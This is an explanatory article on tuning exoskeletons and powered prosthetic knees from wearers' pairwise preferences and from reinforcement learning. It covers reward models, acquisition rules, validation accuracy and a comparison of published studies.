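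With more answers the exact calculation becomes awkward, because each "A is better" cuts away part of the joint bell curve and leaves it lopsided. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, as do the three exoskeleton studies that fit Gaussian processes. The computer first finds the most probable utilities by minimising

½ *u*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*u* − Σ log *P*(answer)

Here *u* lists the utilities of the settings and *K* holds the kernel value for every pair. The first term penalises utilities that vary more sharply between settings than the kernel makes likely, and the second penalises utilities that make the answers unlikely. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this expression has a single minimum, so the computer cannot get stuck at the wrong one. The computer then approximates the probability distribution over the utilities with a bell curve centred on that minimum, using the curvature there to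 set its width. The sharper the curvature, the more precisely the answers determine the utilities.

This flexibility requires more answers. Benavoli simulated a person with three favourite room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees, who answers without error. After 19 comparisons, the model's prediction of whether this person preferred 20 degrees to 18, which had not appeared in any question, was still uncertain. After 40, it was nearly certain. The simulation covers only one parameter with 16 values, although most wearers' timing preferences are probably simpler than one with three separate peaks.

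The length scale also matters more when answers are few. If it is too long, the model smooths away a preference for a narrow range of settings. If it is too short, the model can't use an answer to predict preferences at neighbouring settings. Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale and noise that make the observed answers most probable. Baek et al. and Li et al. fixed theirs beforehand, so part of the landscape they report reflects how smooth they expected it to be.

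### A neural network

A neural network can also serve as the utility function, taking a setting's parameter values as input and returning a score. During training, the same network scores both settings in each comparison, and training adjusts its weights to reduce −log *P*(answer), where *P* usually takes the Bradley–Terry form. Each adjustment raises the preferred setting's score and lowers the other's. The change is large if the network ranked the two wrongly and very small if it ranked them correctly by a wide margin.

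A network can represent peaks, interactions and sudden changes without anyone specifying them. But even a small network, with four inputs and two layers of 16 units, has 369 adjustable weights, far more than one wearer's answers can determine. Developers therefore train the network on other data first. Ramella and colleagues mention an ankle exoskeleton whose pre-trained model was fitted to each wearer through comparisons. Pre-training replaces the assumption of smoothness with a stronger one, that the new wearer resembles the people or simulations behind the earlier data. A single network also gives no measure of uncertainty, which an algorithm needs to look for settings worth trying.

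### Adding ratings

An ordinal rating enters the likelihood through thresholds on the utility scale, the approach of Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*. Each category covers the stretch between two thresholds *b*, and noise blurs the borders:

*P*(category *j*) = *F*((*b*ⱼ − *u*) / *c*) − *F*((*b*ⱼ₋₁ − *u*) / *c*)

*F* is the probit or logistic curve, and *c* is the noise in the ratings. The lowest category has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit. Li and colleagues used four categories, ranging from "very bad" (a gait the wearer never wants to repeat) to "good" (one they would happily keep for a long time). Suppose "good" begins at 0.5 and a gait has a utility of 0.6. With logistic noise of 0.1, the wearer calls the gait good 73% of the time. That falls to 58% with noise of 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities by those of the comparisons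 gives a single likelihood for the ratings and comparisons together.

In their simulations, Li and colleagues assumed that the noise in ratings was five times as large as in comparisons, based on how much a rater has to remember. Ratings were noisy in their experiment with three people, which they suspect was partly due to experience and the order of the gaits. Drift in the wearer's baseline adds to the problem because, in the model, it shifts all the thresholds used for ratings at once, whereas comparisons don't use thresholds.

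Baek and colleagues avoid thresholds by converting ratings into comparisons. If a wearer rated one setting acceptable and another ambiguous, the model counts this as a preference for the first. Each rating adds at most half the weight of a direct answer, however many pairs it creates. This method is simple, but it discards some of the information in the ratings. Two settings that the wearer called unacceptable produce no comparison, and the fitted utilities no longer show how high a setting's utility must be for the wearer to find it acceptable.

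### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons depend only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to the utility of every setting does not change the probability of any answer, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level, however many are collected. A wearer who enjoys every setting and a wearer who finds every setting painful could give the same answers and get the same model. The zero in a Gaussian process is a convention, so it does not separate good settings from bad ones.

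The unit is arbitrary too. A difference of 2.5 with σ at 2 and ε at 1.5 gives the same 69%, 29% and 2% as the earlier example, so a utility of 1.2 for one wearer and 0.8 for another does not mean that the first is more satisfied. Benavoli shows that if a wearer never made mistakes, any stretching of the scale that keeps the settings in order would fit the comparisons equally well. Mistakes help because how often a wearer contradicts themselves indicates how close two settings are in utility.

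Comparisons made at one walking speed also don't show how the best setting at that speed compares with the best at another. These limits don't affect tuning at a single speed, because they don't change which setting is best. But deciding whether the device is worth wearing requires at least some ratings, or a comparison between the chosen setting and walking without the device.

### Testing the assumptions on a moving body

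A reward model should predict answers it was not trained on. Baek and colleagues had six people walk with ankle exoskeletons at three speeds and compare about a hundred settings at each. After five exposures per speed, their best model assigned these held-out answers a typical probability of 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among A, B and tie. A modest score is unsurprising with so little data, but some of the error may come from the model's assumptions.

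All the models above assume that the wearer has one fixed utility function. In the ankle experiment, wearers preferred earlier and stronger pushes as walking speed rose, so pooling answers from different speeds would mix several utility functions. Baek and colleagues also suspect that badly timed strong pushes make people dislike strong pushes in general. If so, the utility of a setting depends on what the wearer felt before it. Utility also changes more slowly with practice and fatigue.

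They also assume the same noise in every answer. This is unlikely during walking, because the same settings do not always produce the same push. Many exoskeletons, including Baek's, estimate the phase of the stride from how long recent strides took. If a wearer speeds up and each stride takes 5% less time, a push set for 50% of the stride arrives at 52.6% until the device adjusts. That shift of 2.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the 2.8% change that wearers in the earlier timing experiment could just detect. Irregular steps, short exposures and tiredness should all make answers less reliable.

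If the noise level σ is wrong, an unexpected answer changes the model's estimates too much or too little. In the worked example, the answer "B" had a probability of 2%. Doubling σ raises that to 16%, so the answer would change the estimates much less. Tucker and colleagues allow a separate σ for each comparison, which helps if the experimenters know which answers to distrust. Baek and colleagues asked participants to redo any answer that contradicted their ratings, and kept only the final version. This removes some mistakes but makes wearers appear more consistent than they are.

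A single utility function implies transitive preferences, so a wearer who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. One violation is weak evidence against this, because a wearer who guesses between three equally good settings will give circular answers a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions gives a stricter test. Under the probit form, a wearer who picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C equally often, should pick A over C 85% of the time. A much lower figure would mean that the noise varies between pairs or that preferences are not transitive.

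Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, argue that some circular preferences are genuine because people judge different pairs by different criteria. This could easily happen in walking. Suppose A pushes hardest and C least, while C feels steadiest and A least steady, with B in between on both. The wearer can't feel the difference in steadiness between A and B or between B and C, so they choose the stronger push, preferring A to B and B to C. The difference in steadiness between A and C is large enough to feel, and the wearer prefers C to A.

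Chau and colleagues replace the difference *u*(A) − *u*(B) with a general function *g*(A, B), which only has to change sign when A and B swap places. Their model predicted preferences better than the standard one on all the real datasets they tried, none of which came from wearable robots. The model needs more data because it has to learn about pairs of settings instead of single ones. And if a wearer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no setting that beats all the others, so the experimenters would have to decide which criterion matters most before calling any setting the best.

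## Choosing which setting the wearer tries next

An acquisition rule determines which setting the wearer tries next. The simplest rule picks pairs of settings at random, which gives a baseline for judging more sophisticated rules.

### What random pairs waste

Most random settings are far from anything the wearer would like, and the share of good ones shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a wearer likes a setting only if every parameter falls within one particular half of its range. With two parameters, a quarter of all settings qualify, so 40 random exposures will include about ten good ones. With six parameters, only one setting in 64 qualifies, and 40 random exposures are slightly more likely than not to include none.

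Random selection also produces pairs for which the model could already predict the wearer's preference. If the model gives a 95% chance that the wearer will prefer A, the wearer walks just as far as when both answers are equally likely, but the answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average instead of one bit.

Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, measured this waste in simulation. They replaced the wearer with standard mathematical test functions and ran each search method 11 times, with 50 comparisons per run after a random start. On the functions with four parameters, random search stalled while the model-based searches kept improving, and the gap was wider than with two parameters. The simulated wearers never made a mistake, and the functions were not based on anyone's walking preferences, so the gap may be a different size for real wearers.

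### Weighing good settings against unknown ones

An invented example shows how the main rules work. After a few answers, the model has estimates for four settings. Setting A has an expected utility of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it is probably good, and its estimate is fairly certain. B has an expected utility of 0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.6. C and D both have an expected utility of −0.8, also with a standard deviation of 0.6. For simplicity, the four uncertainties are independent. Always choosing A would be comfortable for the wearer, but the algorithm would never test whether B is better.

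In Thompson sampling, the algorithm draws one complete set of utilities at random from the model's probability distribution and picks the setting with the highest utility. Each setting's chance of being picked therefore equals the model's probability that it is the best. In the example, that is about 61% for A, 37% for B, and 1% each for C and D. As the wearer gives more answers, the draws vary less and the choices settle on the best settings without anyone adjusting the rule.

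A confidence-bound rule gives each setting a bonus for being uncertain:

score = *m* + κ*s*

Here *m* is the expected utility, *s* is its standard deviation, and κ sets how strongly the search favors uncertain settings. With κ at 1, B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.7, so the wearer tries B. With κ at 0.25, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so the wearer tries A. The experimenters must choose κ, and many lower it as the search goes on.

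Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best utility so far is 0.5, the expected improvement is 0.15 for B and only 0.003 for C or D. This method suits a search based on breath measurements, because every exposure gives a value in watts that later settings can be compared with. Comparisons between settings never measure the utility of the best one so far, so Taddei and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for comparison-based searches.

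They use the expected utility of the best option instead. For each possible pair, the algorithm calculates the average utility of whichever setting turns out better:

E[max(*u*(A), *u*(B))] = E[*u*(A)] + E[max(*u*(B) − *u*(A), 0)]

The last term is the expected improvement of B over A, accounting for uncertainty about A. In the example, the pair A and B scores 0.66, A and C 0.50, B and C 0.34, and C and D −0.46, so the wearer compares A with B next. Taddei and colleagues replaced Thompson sampling with this rule, but their simulations compared it only with choosing pairs at random, so they do not show whether the rule works better than Thompson sampling.

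### Questions the wearer can answer

The model learns nothing from an answer if the wearer is guessing. For this reason, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues that a good question is one whose answer the model cannot predict but the person can easily give. The paper studied robots that learn what people want by asking them to choose between movements. Earlier methods had looked for questions whose answers the robot could not predict. The paper proves that, by the standard of one popular method, showing the same movement twice is a perfect question, because the robot cannot predict the answer, even though the person has no basis for choosing.

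Their alternative is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about the utilities. For a comparison it can be written as

*I* = *H*(answer) − E[*H*(answer | *u*)]

*H* is entropy, which is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when one answer is certain. The first term is the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the wearer's utilities were known exactly, due to noise in the wearer's judgement. Subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer.

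With the noise level σ at 0.20, comparing A with B in the example gives 0.96 − 0.30, or 0.66 bits. Comparing two almost equally good settings, whose utilities are already well estimated and differ by about 0.05, gives 1 − 0.97, or 0.03 bits. In simulations and a user study, none of which involved a wearable device, questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer and helped the robot learn faster.

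Comparing C with D gives 0.76 bits, more than comparing A with B, because the model's estimates for C and D are so uncertain. Choosing by information gain would therefore make the wearer walk with two settings they will probably dislike. That makes sense for mapping the wearer's preferences across all settings, but less for finding one good setting. ROIAL, the algorithm Li and colleagues use to map preferences on Atalante, uses information gain but steers away from gaits the wearer is likely to dislike.

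Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when to stop. Each question carries a penalty, measured in bits, and the algorithm stops when even the best remaining question would yield less information than its penalty. Under their assumptions, continuing past that point would not help, because each answer leaves less to learn from the next. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, the algorithm would ask the wearer to compare A with B but not two nearly equal settings. The penalty is hard to set because someone has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of walking.

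Simpler stopping rules can end a search even when the wearer is guessing. In one of Taddei's two algorithms, the wearer repeatedly compares their current favourite with a challenger until the favourite wins three times in a row, or for at most 15 comparisons. Participants needed 10.3 comparisons on average, which Taddei and colleagues take as a sign of efficiency. But a wearer who chose by tossing a coin would also average about ten, because runs of three are common. The average therefore doesn't show that these participants were not guessing.

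### Keeping the choices far enough apart

Late in a search, the best candidates are close together, so any rule that favours good settings may give the wearer a pair they can't tell apart. Taddei's participants sometimes struggled with such pairs towards the end of a run. If the wearer has to choose anyway, the model records a guess as a preference.

Arens, Quirk and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, built the just-noticeable difference into the search. Their suit helps people lift and lower objects, and two numbers, called gains, set how much it helps with each. In separate experiments, they measured the just-noticeable difference for each gain while holding the other fixed.

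In the tuning experiment, the algorithm chose settings with a confidence-bound rule that took these thresholds into account. Participants had to pick a favourite in each of 12 comparisons, and ties were not allowed. Arens and colleagues wanted to keep the number of comparisons low because lifting is tiring and judging each lift takes concentration. Each person's preferred settings were consistent, but preferences differed between people. Overall, participants wanted more help with lifting than with lowering.

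A minimum distance between settings limits how precisely the search can locate the wearer's favourite, but the wearer loses little because they could not feel a finer adjustment. The smallest change a wearer can feel varies several-fold between people, at least for ankle devices, so a minimum distance based on the average will be too large for some wearers and too small for others.

### From one gait parameter to six

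The line of work on Atalante began with CoSpar, an algorithm Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2019. In each trial, CoSpar makes one Thompson draw and has the wearer walk with the gait that the draw ranks highest. The wearer then compares this gait with the previous one and may suggest a correction. CoSpar updates the reward model with this feedback before the next draw.

Comparing each gait with the one before it gives more comparisons for the same amount of walking. Twenty trials give 19 comparisons this way, but only ten if the gaits are compared in separate pairs. CoSpar can also use comparisons with earlier gaits, but participants found it difficult to remember more than two trials at once. When consecutive gaits are compared, every gait except the first and last appears in two comparisons, so one stumble can distort two answers that the model treats as independent.

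Three able-bodied people used CoSpar to choose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each of 20 trials, they could ask for a step longer or shorter by 10% or 20% of the range. After five trials, the model had identified a fairly narrow preferred region for each person. To test the final models, Tucker and colleagues had each participant walk with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three participants ranked them as predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The test was easy, though, because Tucker and colleagues chose three gaits that were far apart in utility.

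One of the three also tuned step length with step duration, and then step length with step width. The rankings again agreed with the model. Tuning many more parameters at once was impractical because CoSpar recalculates the utility of every possible gait after each answer. Six parameters with ten values each make a million gaits, and the table of correlations between them would have a trillion entries.

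Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with LineCoSpar, which searches one line at a time:

1. Find the gait with the highest expected utility so far.
2. Draw a line through it in a random direction and mark evenly spaced gaits along the line.
3. Add every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
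4. Make a Thompson draw over this short list and have the wearer try the gait it ranks highest.
5. Ask for a comparison with the previous gait and a correction, then update the model.

By the thirtieth trial, the list contains the gaits on the line and at most 58 others, so the calculation is very fast. Because a random line changes all the parameters at once, the search can also find improvements that require changing two timings together, which people tend to miss when they adjust one timing at a time.

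However, restricting the search to a line slows it down. In Taddei's simulations, a version of LineCoSpar improved more slowly than an algorithm that considered the whole range at every step. The whole-range search took more computing time, but the difference was negligible compared with the time a person spends walking.

Six able-bodied people with no exoskeleton experience used LineCoSpar to tune step length, step duration, step width, step height, and pelvic roll and pitch. Each completed 30 trials in about an hour and could repeat a gait before answering. Then, without being told of the change, they compared the algorithm's best gait with four random ones. Four participants preferred the tuned gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. In total, participants preferred the tuned gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, and guessing would produce a result at least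 that high less than once in a thousand experiments.

How much the suggested corrections contributed is less clear. They sped up the search in simulations of both algorithms, and LineCoSpar used them to reach good settings for six parameters in about 20 trials. But the simulated corrections were always improvements, whereas a real wearer may ask for a longer step and then dislike it. The simulated functions were also easy to optimize, because their formula, as printed, is linear in every parameter, so the best setting always lies in a corner of the range.

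### A short list of torque profiles

Ramella and colleagues avoided the large calculation by having the algorithm draw its questions from a fixed list of candidates. They randomly generated 40 torque profiles for the hip exoskeleton, each with its own values for the six features. They chose this number in a pilot so that wearers could tell the profiles apart, and they did not expect more profiles to help.

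Each of the eight healthy participants first walked for ten minutes with a standard profile. They then made 12 comparisons. In each, they walked for 20 seconds with one profile, five seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another profile, then said which they preferred. The comparisons took nine minutes of walking, plus the time taken to answer.

After each answer, the algorithm updated its estimate of the six feature weights. It repeatedly proposed a small change to the weights and accepted any change that fitted the answers better. It sometimes accepted a change that fitted them worse, but the worse the fit, the less likely it was to do so. The accepted weights show which values are plausible and how uncertain they are. The algorithm used them to choose the next pair, but Ramella and colleagues do not name the acquisition rule it followed.

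The search may have missed the best profile even though the weights settled quickly. Forty points are a sparse sample of six features. Splitting each feature's range in half would already give 64 combinations, more than the list could cover.

In the validation test, which failed on rise times for half the participants, the altered versions differed a lot from each favourite. Peak torques changed by 2 newton metres within a permitted range 3 newton metres wide, and peak and rise times changed by 7% of the stride within ranges 10% wide. Because the test altered particular features, it could show which part of the profile the search had failed to determine, which a comparison with a completely random profile cannot do.

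### Narrowing the candidates as answers arrive

The search by Liu and colleagues also tuned six numbers for a hip exoskeleton, the timing and torque of three points on the torque curve, but its list of candidates changed after every answer. In each round, the computer drew 90% of the candidates from a bell-shaped distribution centred on settings that scored highly in the model. It drew the rest from the whole range so that the search could escape from a mediocre region.

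The algorithm scores the candidates with a confidence-bound rule and picks two. It gives one a larger bonus for uncertainty than the other, so the wearer usually compares a setting whose estimate is more uncertain with one whose estimate is less so. If the wearer has no preference, the algorithm records one vote for each setting, which leaves the average of the estimates unchanged but reduces the uncertainty about whether the two are close.

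Liu and colleagues also shrink the bonus over time so that the search explores early and settles later. With the decay factor they report, though, the bonus multiplier falls by only about 10% over 20 rounds, so the search settles mainly because the cloud of candidates moves and narrows. Without the cloud, its choices were still fluctuating after 20 rounds. However, a search that draws most of its candidates from a shrinking region will look stable even if it has settled in the wrong place. Their simulation could not reveal this problem because its utility function had only one peak.

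Five healthy people who were already familiar with the exoskeleton used the algorithm at three walking speeds, completing two runs at each. A run of 20 comparisons and the validation that followed took about 21 minutes in total. In the validation, participants chose between the tuned profile and random ones without being told the search had ended. They picked the tuned profile 90.7% of the time, which is consistent with 136 out of 150 choices.

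Liu and colleagues also report that the tuned torque cut metabolic cost by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", which meant walking with the 3.8-kilogram exoskeleton switched off. Compared with walking without the exoskeleton, the reduction was 8.6% at the slowest speed, 9.3% at the middle speed and 13.0% at the fastest. Only two or three people took part in these tests.

The energy test did not include a random or standard torque profile, so it cannot show how much of the saving came from the tuning. A test of muscle activity did compare tuned profiles with random ones. Averaged over two people, activity was about 19% higher with the random profiles at the slowest speed and 23% higher at the middle speed. This favours tuning, but two people is a very small sample.

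### What validation accuracy measures

Validation accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the wearer prefers the tuned setting. Random guessing would give about 50%. A high figure shows that the wearer can feel the difference and prefers the tuned setting to the alternatives tested, but not that the tuned setting is the best one. If wearers made no mistakes, a setting better than 90% of all settings would win 90% of its comparisons with random ones, yet in a grid of a million settings, 100,000 would still be better. Real wearers do make mistakes, so even the best setting would lose some comparisons, and a score of 90% may understate how well the search worked.

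Accuracy also depends on the profiles that the tuned one is compared with. Liu and colleagues found lower accuracy when the random profile resembled the tuned one. A study that draws its random profiles from a wider range, including some that feel awful, will therefore report higher accuracy for the same quality of tuning.

Repeating the whole search reveals more, because it shows whether the results agree. Taddei's participants each ran the search three times, tuning four parameters of a powered knee prosthesis, and then compared each result with three random settings. In the version that stopped after three wins in a row, one person with an above-knee amputation and two able-bodied people wearing an adaptor preferred the tuned setting in 25 of 27 comparisons (93%). But a participant's three runs often ended at different settings. For one able-bodied participant, the stiffness that controls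 how the knee bends for the swing ended at its minimum in two runs and its maximum in the other.

This participant may not have cared about that stiffness, several combinations may have felt equally good, or the search may have stopped too soon. Validation against random settings cannot show which explanation is right, because the chosen setting could beat a random one in all three cases.

A second person with an above-knee amputation used Taddei's other algorithm, which searches the whole range and took about 35 comparisons per run. This person preferred the tuned settings in six of nine comparisons. Someone guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time. In two of the three comparisons that the tuned settings lost, the knee's maximum bend was almost the same with both settings, so the person may not have felt a difference. The third run was less stable than the others, and Taddei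 and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause.

None of these tests shows whether the wearer needed a personal setting. To find out, the wearer would have to compare their tuned setting with another person's, or with the average of everyone's, without knowing which was which. Someone who prefers their tuned setting to nine out of ten random ones might like the average setting just as much.

### Comparing the number of exposures

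The studies report the length of a search in iterations, but an iteration can mean one exposure or two, so the table also gives the number of exposures. This count excludes exposures during familiarisation and validation, as well as voluntary repeats.

| Study | Parameters | Comparisons | Exposures | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, CoSpar | 1 or 2 | up to 19 | 20 | Rankings of three gaits matched the model |
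| Tucker and colleagues, LineCoSpar | 6 | up to 29 | 30 | Tuned gait won 20 of 24 against random gaits |
| Ramella and colleagues | 6 | 12 | 24 | Failed for 4 of 8 people when rise times changed |
| Arens and colleagues | 2 | 12 | up to 24 | Preferred settings consistent within each person |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 40 | Tuned profile won 90.7% against random profiles |
| Taddei and colleagues, stopping after three wins | 4 | about 10, after 5 random pairs | about 21, plus 10 at the start | Tuned setting won 25 of 27 against random settings |
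| Taddei and colleagues, whole range | 4 | about 35, after 15 random pairs | about 70, plus 30 at the start | Tuned setting won 6 of 9 against random settings |
| Schäfer and colleagues, self-tuning | 4 | none | 30.5 | Energy use measured |

Liu and colleagues compare their 20 iterations with 20 in the Harvard study of the textile hip suit and 50 in a 2023 study of ankle exoskeletons by Lee and colleagues. Lee's team started from a model trained on other people's answers. But an iteration on the Harvard suit was one two-minute exposure with a breathing mask, while in Liu's study it was two exposures of less than half a minute each. The Harvard search therefore involved half as many exposures as Liu's but about twice as much walking time.

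The answers also differ in how much information they carry. LineCoSpar's participants could give up to 29 comparisons and 30 corrections in 30 exposures, whereas Ramella's gave 12 comparisons in 24 exposures. Prior experience also matters, and Liu's participants, unlike LineCoSpar's, had used the exoskeleton before.

The number of parameters is an equally rough guide to how hard a search is. In the LineCoSpar study, step height ranged only from 6.5 to 7.5 centimetres, a difference the wearer may hardly have noticed. A search over six parameters is much easier if two or three barely matter than if all six have wide ranges and interact.

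Most of the searches used between 20 and 40 exposures, whether they tuned one parameter or six. If the difficulty of the task had determined the number, it should have risen steeply with the number of parameters. The limit was more likely the wearer's patience and energy. Ramella and colleagues chose 12 comparisons in a pilot partly to avoid fatigue, and most of the other studies also fixed the number in advance. The 20 iterations reported for six parameters are therefore the number the experimenters chose to run, which may differ from the number the problem required.

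## Reinforcement learning and human feedback in prosthetic limbs

To fit a powered prosthesis in a clinic, the prosthetist watches the patient walk, asks how the leg feels, changes a few settings and watches again. Tuning the knee-and-ankle prosthesis with 140 parameters still took up to five hours after its developers had worked out which parameters could change together. Liu and colleagues, who studied automatic tuning of Össur's Power Knee, point out that clinical evaluations often don't report how the prosthetist tuned the device or by what criteria. When such an evaluation finds no benefit, the cause may be either the prosthesis or its tuning.

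### Fewer controls for the prosthetist

One way to save time is to give the prosthetist a few controls with clear meanings. In *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*, Reznick, Best and Gregg (2025) built a screen with five such controls for a powered knee and ankle. The controls set how much the knee resists bending at heel strike, how far it bends during swing, how hard the ankle pushes off, and how much the knee helps with standing up and with sitting down. Software converts each setting into the polynomial coefficients the controller uses.

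The prosthetist tunes the prosthesis only for walking on level ground. In measurements of ten able-bodied people, how a person's walking differed from the average on level ground was a good estimate of how it differed on a slope, so the software adds the same difference to the ramp settings.

A prosthetist tried the screen with a 27-year-old man who had an above-knee amputation. The man first felt a high and a low value of each control, then chose between pairs of settings, as in an eye exam, until he and the prosthetist were both satisfied. Eight rounds of adjustment for walking took about two minutes each, and five rounds for standing and sitting took about one minute each. His final settings had 50% more push-off than the standard controller and a knee 25% stiffer at heel strike. Peak ankle torque rose by only 20% to 29%, possibly because he did not load the leg in a way that used the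 extra push-off.

He then compared the tuned and standard controllers without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned controller for standing up but the standard one for walking. Reznick and colleagues suspect that he was used to the standard controller and had too little time with the tuned one. A long series of small choices may also have led him to more push-off than he wanted. With only one participant, there is no way to tell which explanation is right. In normal practice he would have taken the leg home and come back after a few weeks for a second adjustment, but the research hardware did not allow this.

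In the same session, the wearer noticed changes in torque more readily, while the clinicians noticed changes in movement. This difference shows why prosthetists ask wearers for feedback as well as watching them move.

### How a tuning policy works

Reinforcement learning automates the adjustments using only data about movement. The algorithm makes a change, receives a number called the reward, and learns which changes bring the most reward over time. He (Helen) Huang of North Carolina State University and Jennie Si of Arizona State University have led much of this work on prosthetic knees. In 2019, NC State announced their first system to tune a robotic knee by reinforcement learning alone. It started from random values and set all 12 parameters in about ten minutes.

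A tuning policy takes the current error in the knee's motion, called the state, and returns a change to the parameters, called the action. In the Power Knee study, Liu and colleagues describe the motion by four angles: the greatest and least bend while the foot is on the ground, and the greatest and least bend during the swing. The error in each angle is

*x* = (measured angle − target angle) / *h*

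Here *h* is half the width of the range that the experimenters allow for that angle. The action consists of four changes, *a*₁ to *a*₄, one for each setting that Össur offers prosthetists. No change may exceed 15% of the setting's range. The reward is

*r* = −(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² + *x*₄²) − 0.3(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + *a*₄²)

with the errors measured after the change. The highest possible reward is zero, when the knee is on target and the settings stay as they are.

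Suppose the knee should bend to 63° during the swing but reaches only 45°, and the other three angles are right. The permitted range is 40° to 80°, so *h* is 20 and the error is −0.9. The policy raises one setting by 15% of its range. The knee then bends to 53°, which shrinks the error to −0.5, and the reward is −0.25 − 0.007, or about −0.26.

In this example, the penalty for changing the settings hardly matters, and the permitted ranges matter much more. The least bend in the swing may vary only between 4° and 13°, so *h* is 4.5, and an error of one degree there counts about 20 times as much as an error of one degree in the greatest bend. This ratio comes from the variability of earlier gait data and from safety limits, with no input from wearers.

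A change that helps now may make the next one harder, so the policy aims for the highest total over all future steps, with later rewards counting for less:

*Q* = *r*₀ + 0.95*r*₁ + 0.95²*r*₂ + …

The algorithm of Li and colleagues, called policy iteration with constraint embedded (PICE), predicts this total from the four errors and the four proposed changes, using a quadratic formula with 36 coefficients. Every reward is zero or negative, so the total cannot be positive, but a formula fitted to a few dozen steps might still predict a positive one. PICE therefore allows only coefficients that never produce a positive prediction. This constraint also gives the predicted total the shape of a dome, so the computer cannot settle on the wrong maximum when it looks for the best change.

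The policy remains useful after tuning, which is an advantage over a search for one best setting. If the wearer's gait changes later, the policy can start again from the new error.

### Four trials on a commercial knee

In earlier treadmill tests, PICE had tuned 12 parameters within 45 steps. Patients in clinics can rarely walk that long without interruption, so Liu and colleagues had people walk at their own speed along a five-metre walkway, in a safety harness, constantly stopping and turning. The algorithm used only the knee's sensors and a laptop. It changed the settings every six strides, based on the average of the last four strides, and excluded strides in which the person was starting, stopping or turning.

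The policy was learned from data on one man, who walked on a treadmill while the researchers made 150 random adjustments. Three other men then used the policy. All four were non-disabled and wore the knee on an adapter attached to a bent leg. A trial succeeded if, within ten minutes of walking, all four angles were close to their targets and the reward was above −0.5 in at least four of the last five tuning steps. The tolerance was 1.4° for the least bend in the swing and 6° for the greatest.

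All four trials succeeded. With the same target, the three men needed 8, 10 and 18 tuning steps, or 1.7, 2.3 and 4.2 minutes of walking. One of them also tried a second target with a straighter knee and reached it in 8 tuning steps. Across the trials, the errors in the four angles fell by 64% to 90% on average.

The same man stumbled in both his trials, at the second and third tuning steps. His greatest bend in stance was then about 7° off target in one trial and 14° in the other. The bend recovered within one tuning step each time, and nobody fell or needed the harness. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but a person with an amputation controls the prosthesis through a socket on a shortened thigh and might not recover from a stumble so easily.

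The algorithm updated its policy every 12 steps, so only the 18-step trial lasted long enough for an update. That update cut the error in the policy's predictions by 47%, a figure based on six tuning steps. The other three trials used the policy learned from the first man without changing it. Either these men walked alike, or the link between Össur's settings and the knee's motion depends little on who is wearing it. The second possibility would make the policy easy to reuse, but would also leave little to learn from each wearer.

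Results from people without amputations may not apply to people with them. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, Fylstra, Lee and colleagues (2022) tuned 12 knee parameters for seven people without an amputation and four with an amputation through or above the knee. Earlier work had shown that the knee's angles reach their targets more easily than its timing, because the wearer decides when the foot lands and leaves the ground. The researchers therefore used a screen to show participants how long they were standing on the prosthesis and asked them to keep to a target. This shortened the tuning for people without an amputation but not for those with one.

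Starting reinforcement learning from a poor policy is also risky. In *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (Le, Posh and colleagues, 2026), learning that began with the standard controller worsened results for two of three people with above-knee amputations, while learning that began in simulation was stable.

### A target chosen in advance

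The reward in all these knee studies measures the distance from a target that the researchers chose, and it does not account for what the wearer wants. If a wearer dislikes the target motion, a better policy only reproduces it more closely.

The Power Knee study may be an example. With the straighter second target, all four angles ended within their limits, so the trial was a success as measured by the reward, but the swing varied much more from stride to stride. Liu and colleagues suspect that the participant felt his toes were too close to the ground.

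In ASU's *Reinforcement learning steps robotic prosthetics forward* (2019), Huang acknowledged that the team had aimed for normal knee motion and had not considered symmetry or the user's preference. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) called the prescribed target subjective and replaced it with the motion of the wearer's other knee. They showed that this was feasible in simulations and with two able-bodied people. Copying the other knee makes the target personal, but it requires that knee to be intact, and its motion may differ from what the wearer would like the prosthesis to do.

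### Letting the wearer choose the curve

Alili, Nalam and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning*, let wearers set the target themselves. The wearer uses a remote control to move four points on the knee-angle curve up or down. Reinforcement learning then tunes 12 parameters to produce the new curve. Ten people took part, five of them with above-knee amputations.

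Each new curve took about two and a half minutes of walking to tune, so participants could not explore as freely as with a dial. On the first day they began with the "normative" curve, the average for people without an amputation. As instructed, they moved each point 3° up and 3° down, keeping the others in place. They walked for 45 seconds on each version and picked their favorite for each point. On the second day they tried the combined curve and adjusted it until they were satisfied. Because they had judged each point separately, they could have missed a better combination.

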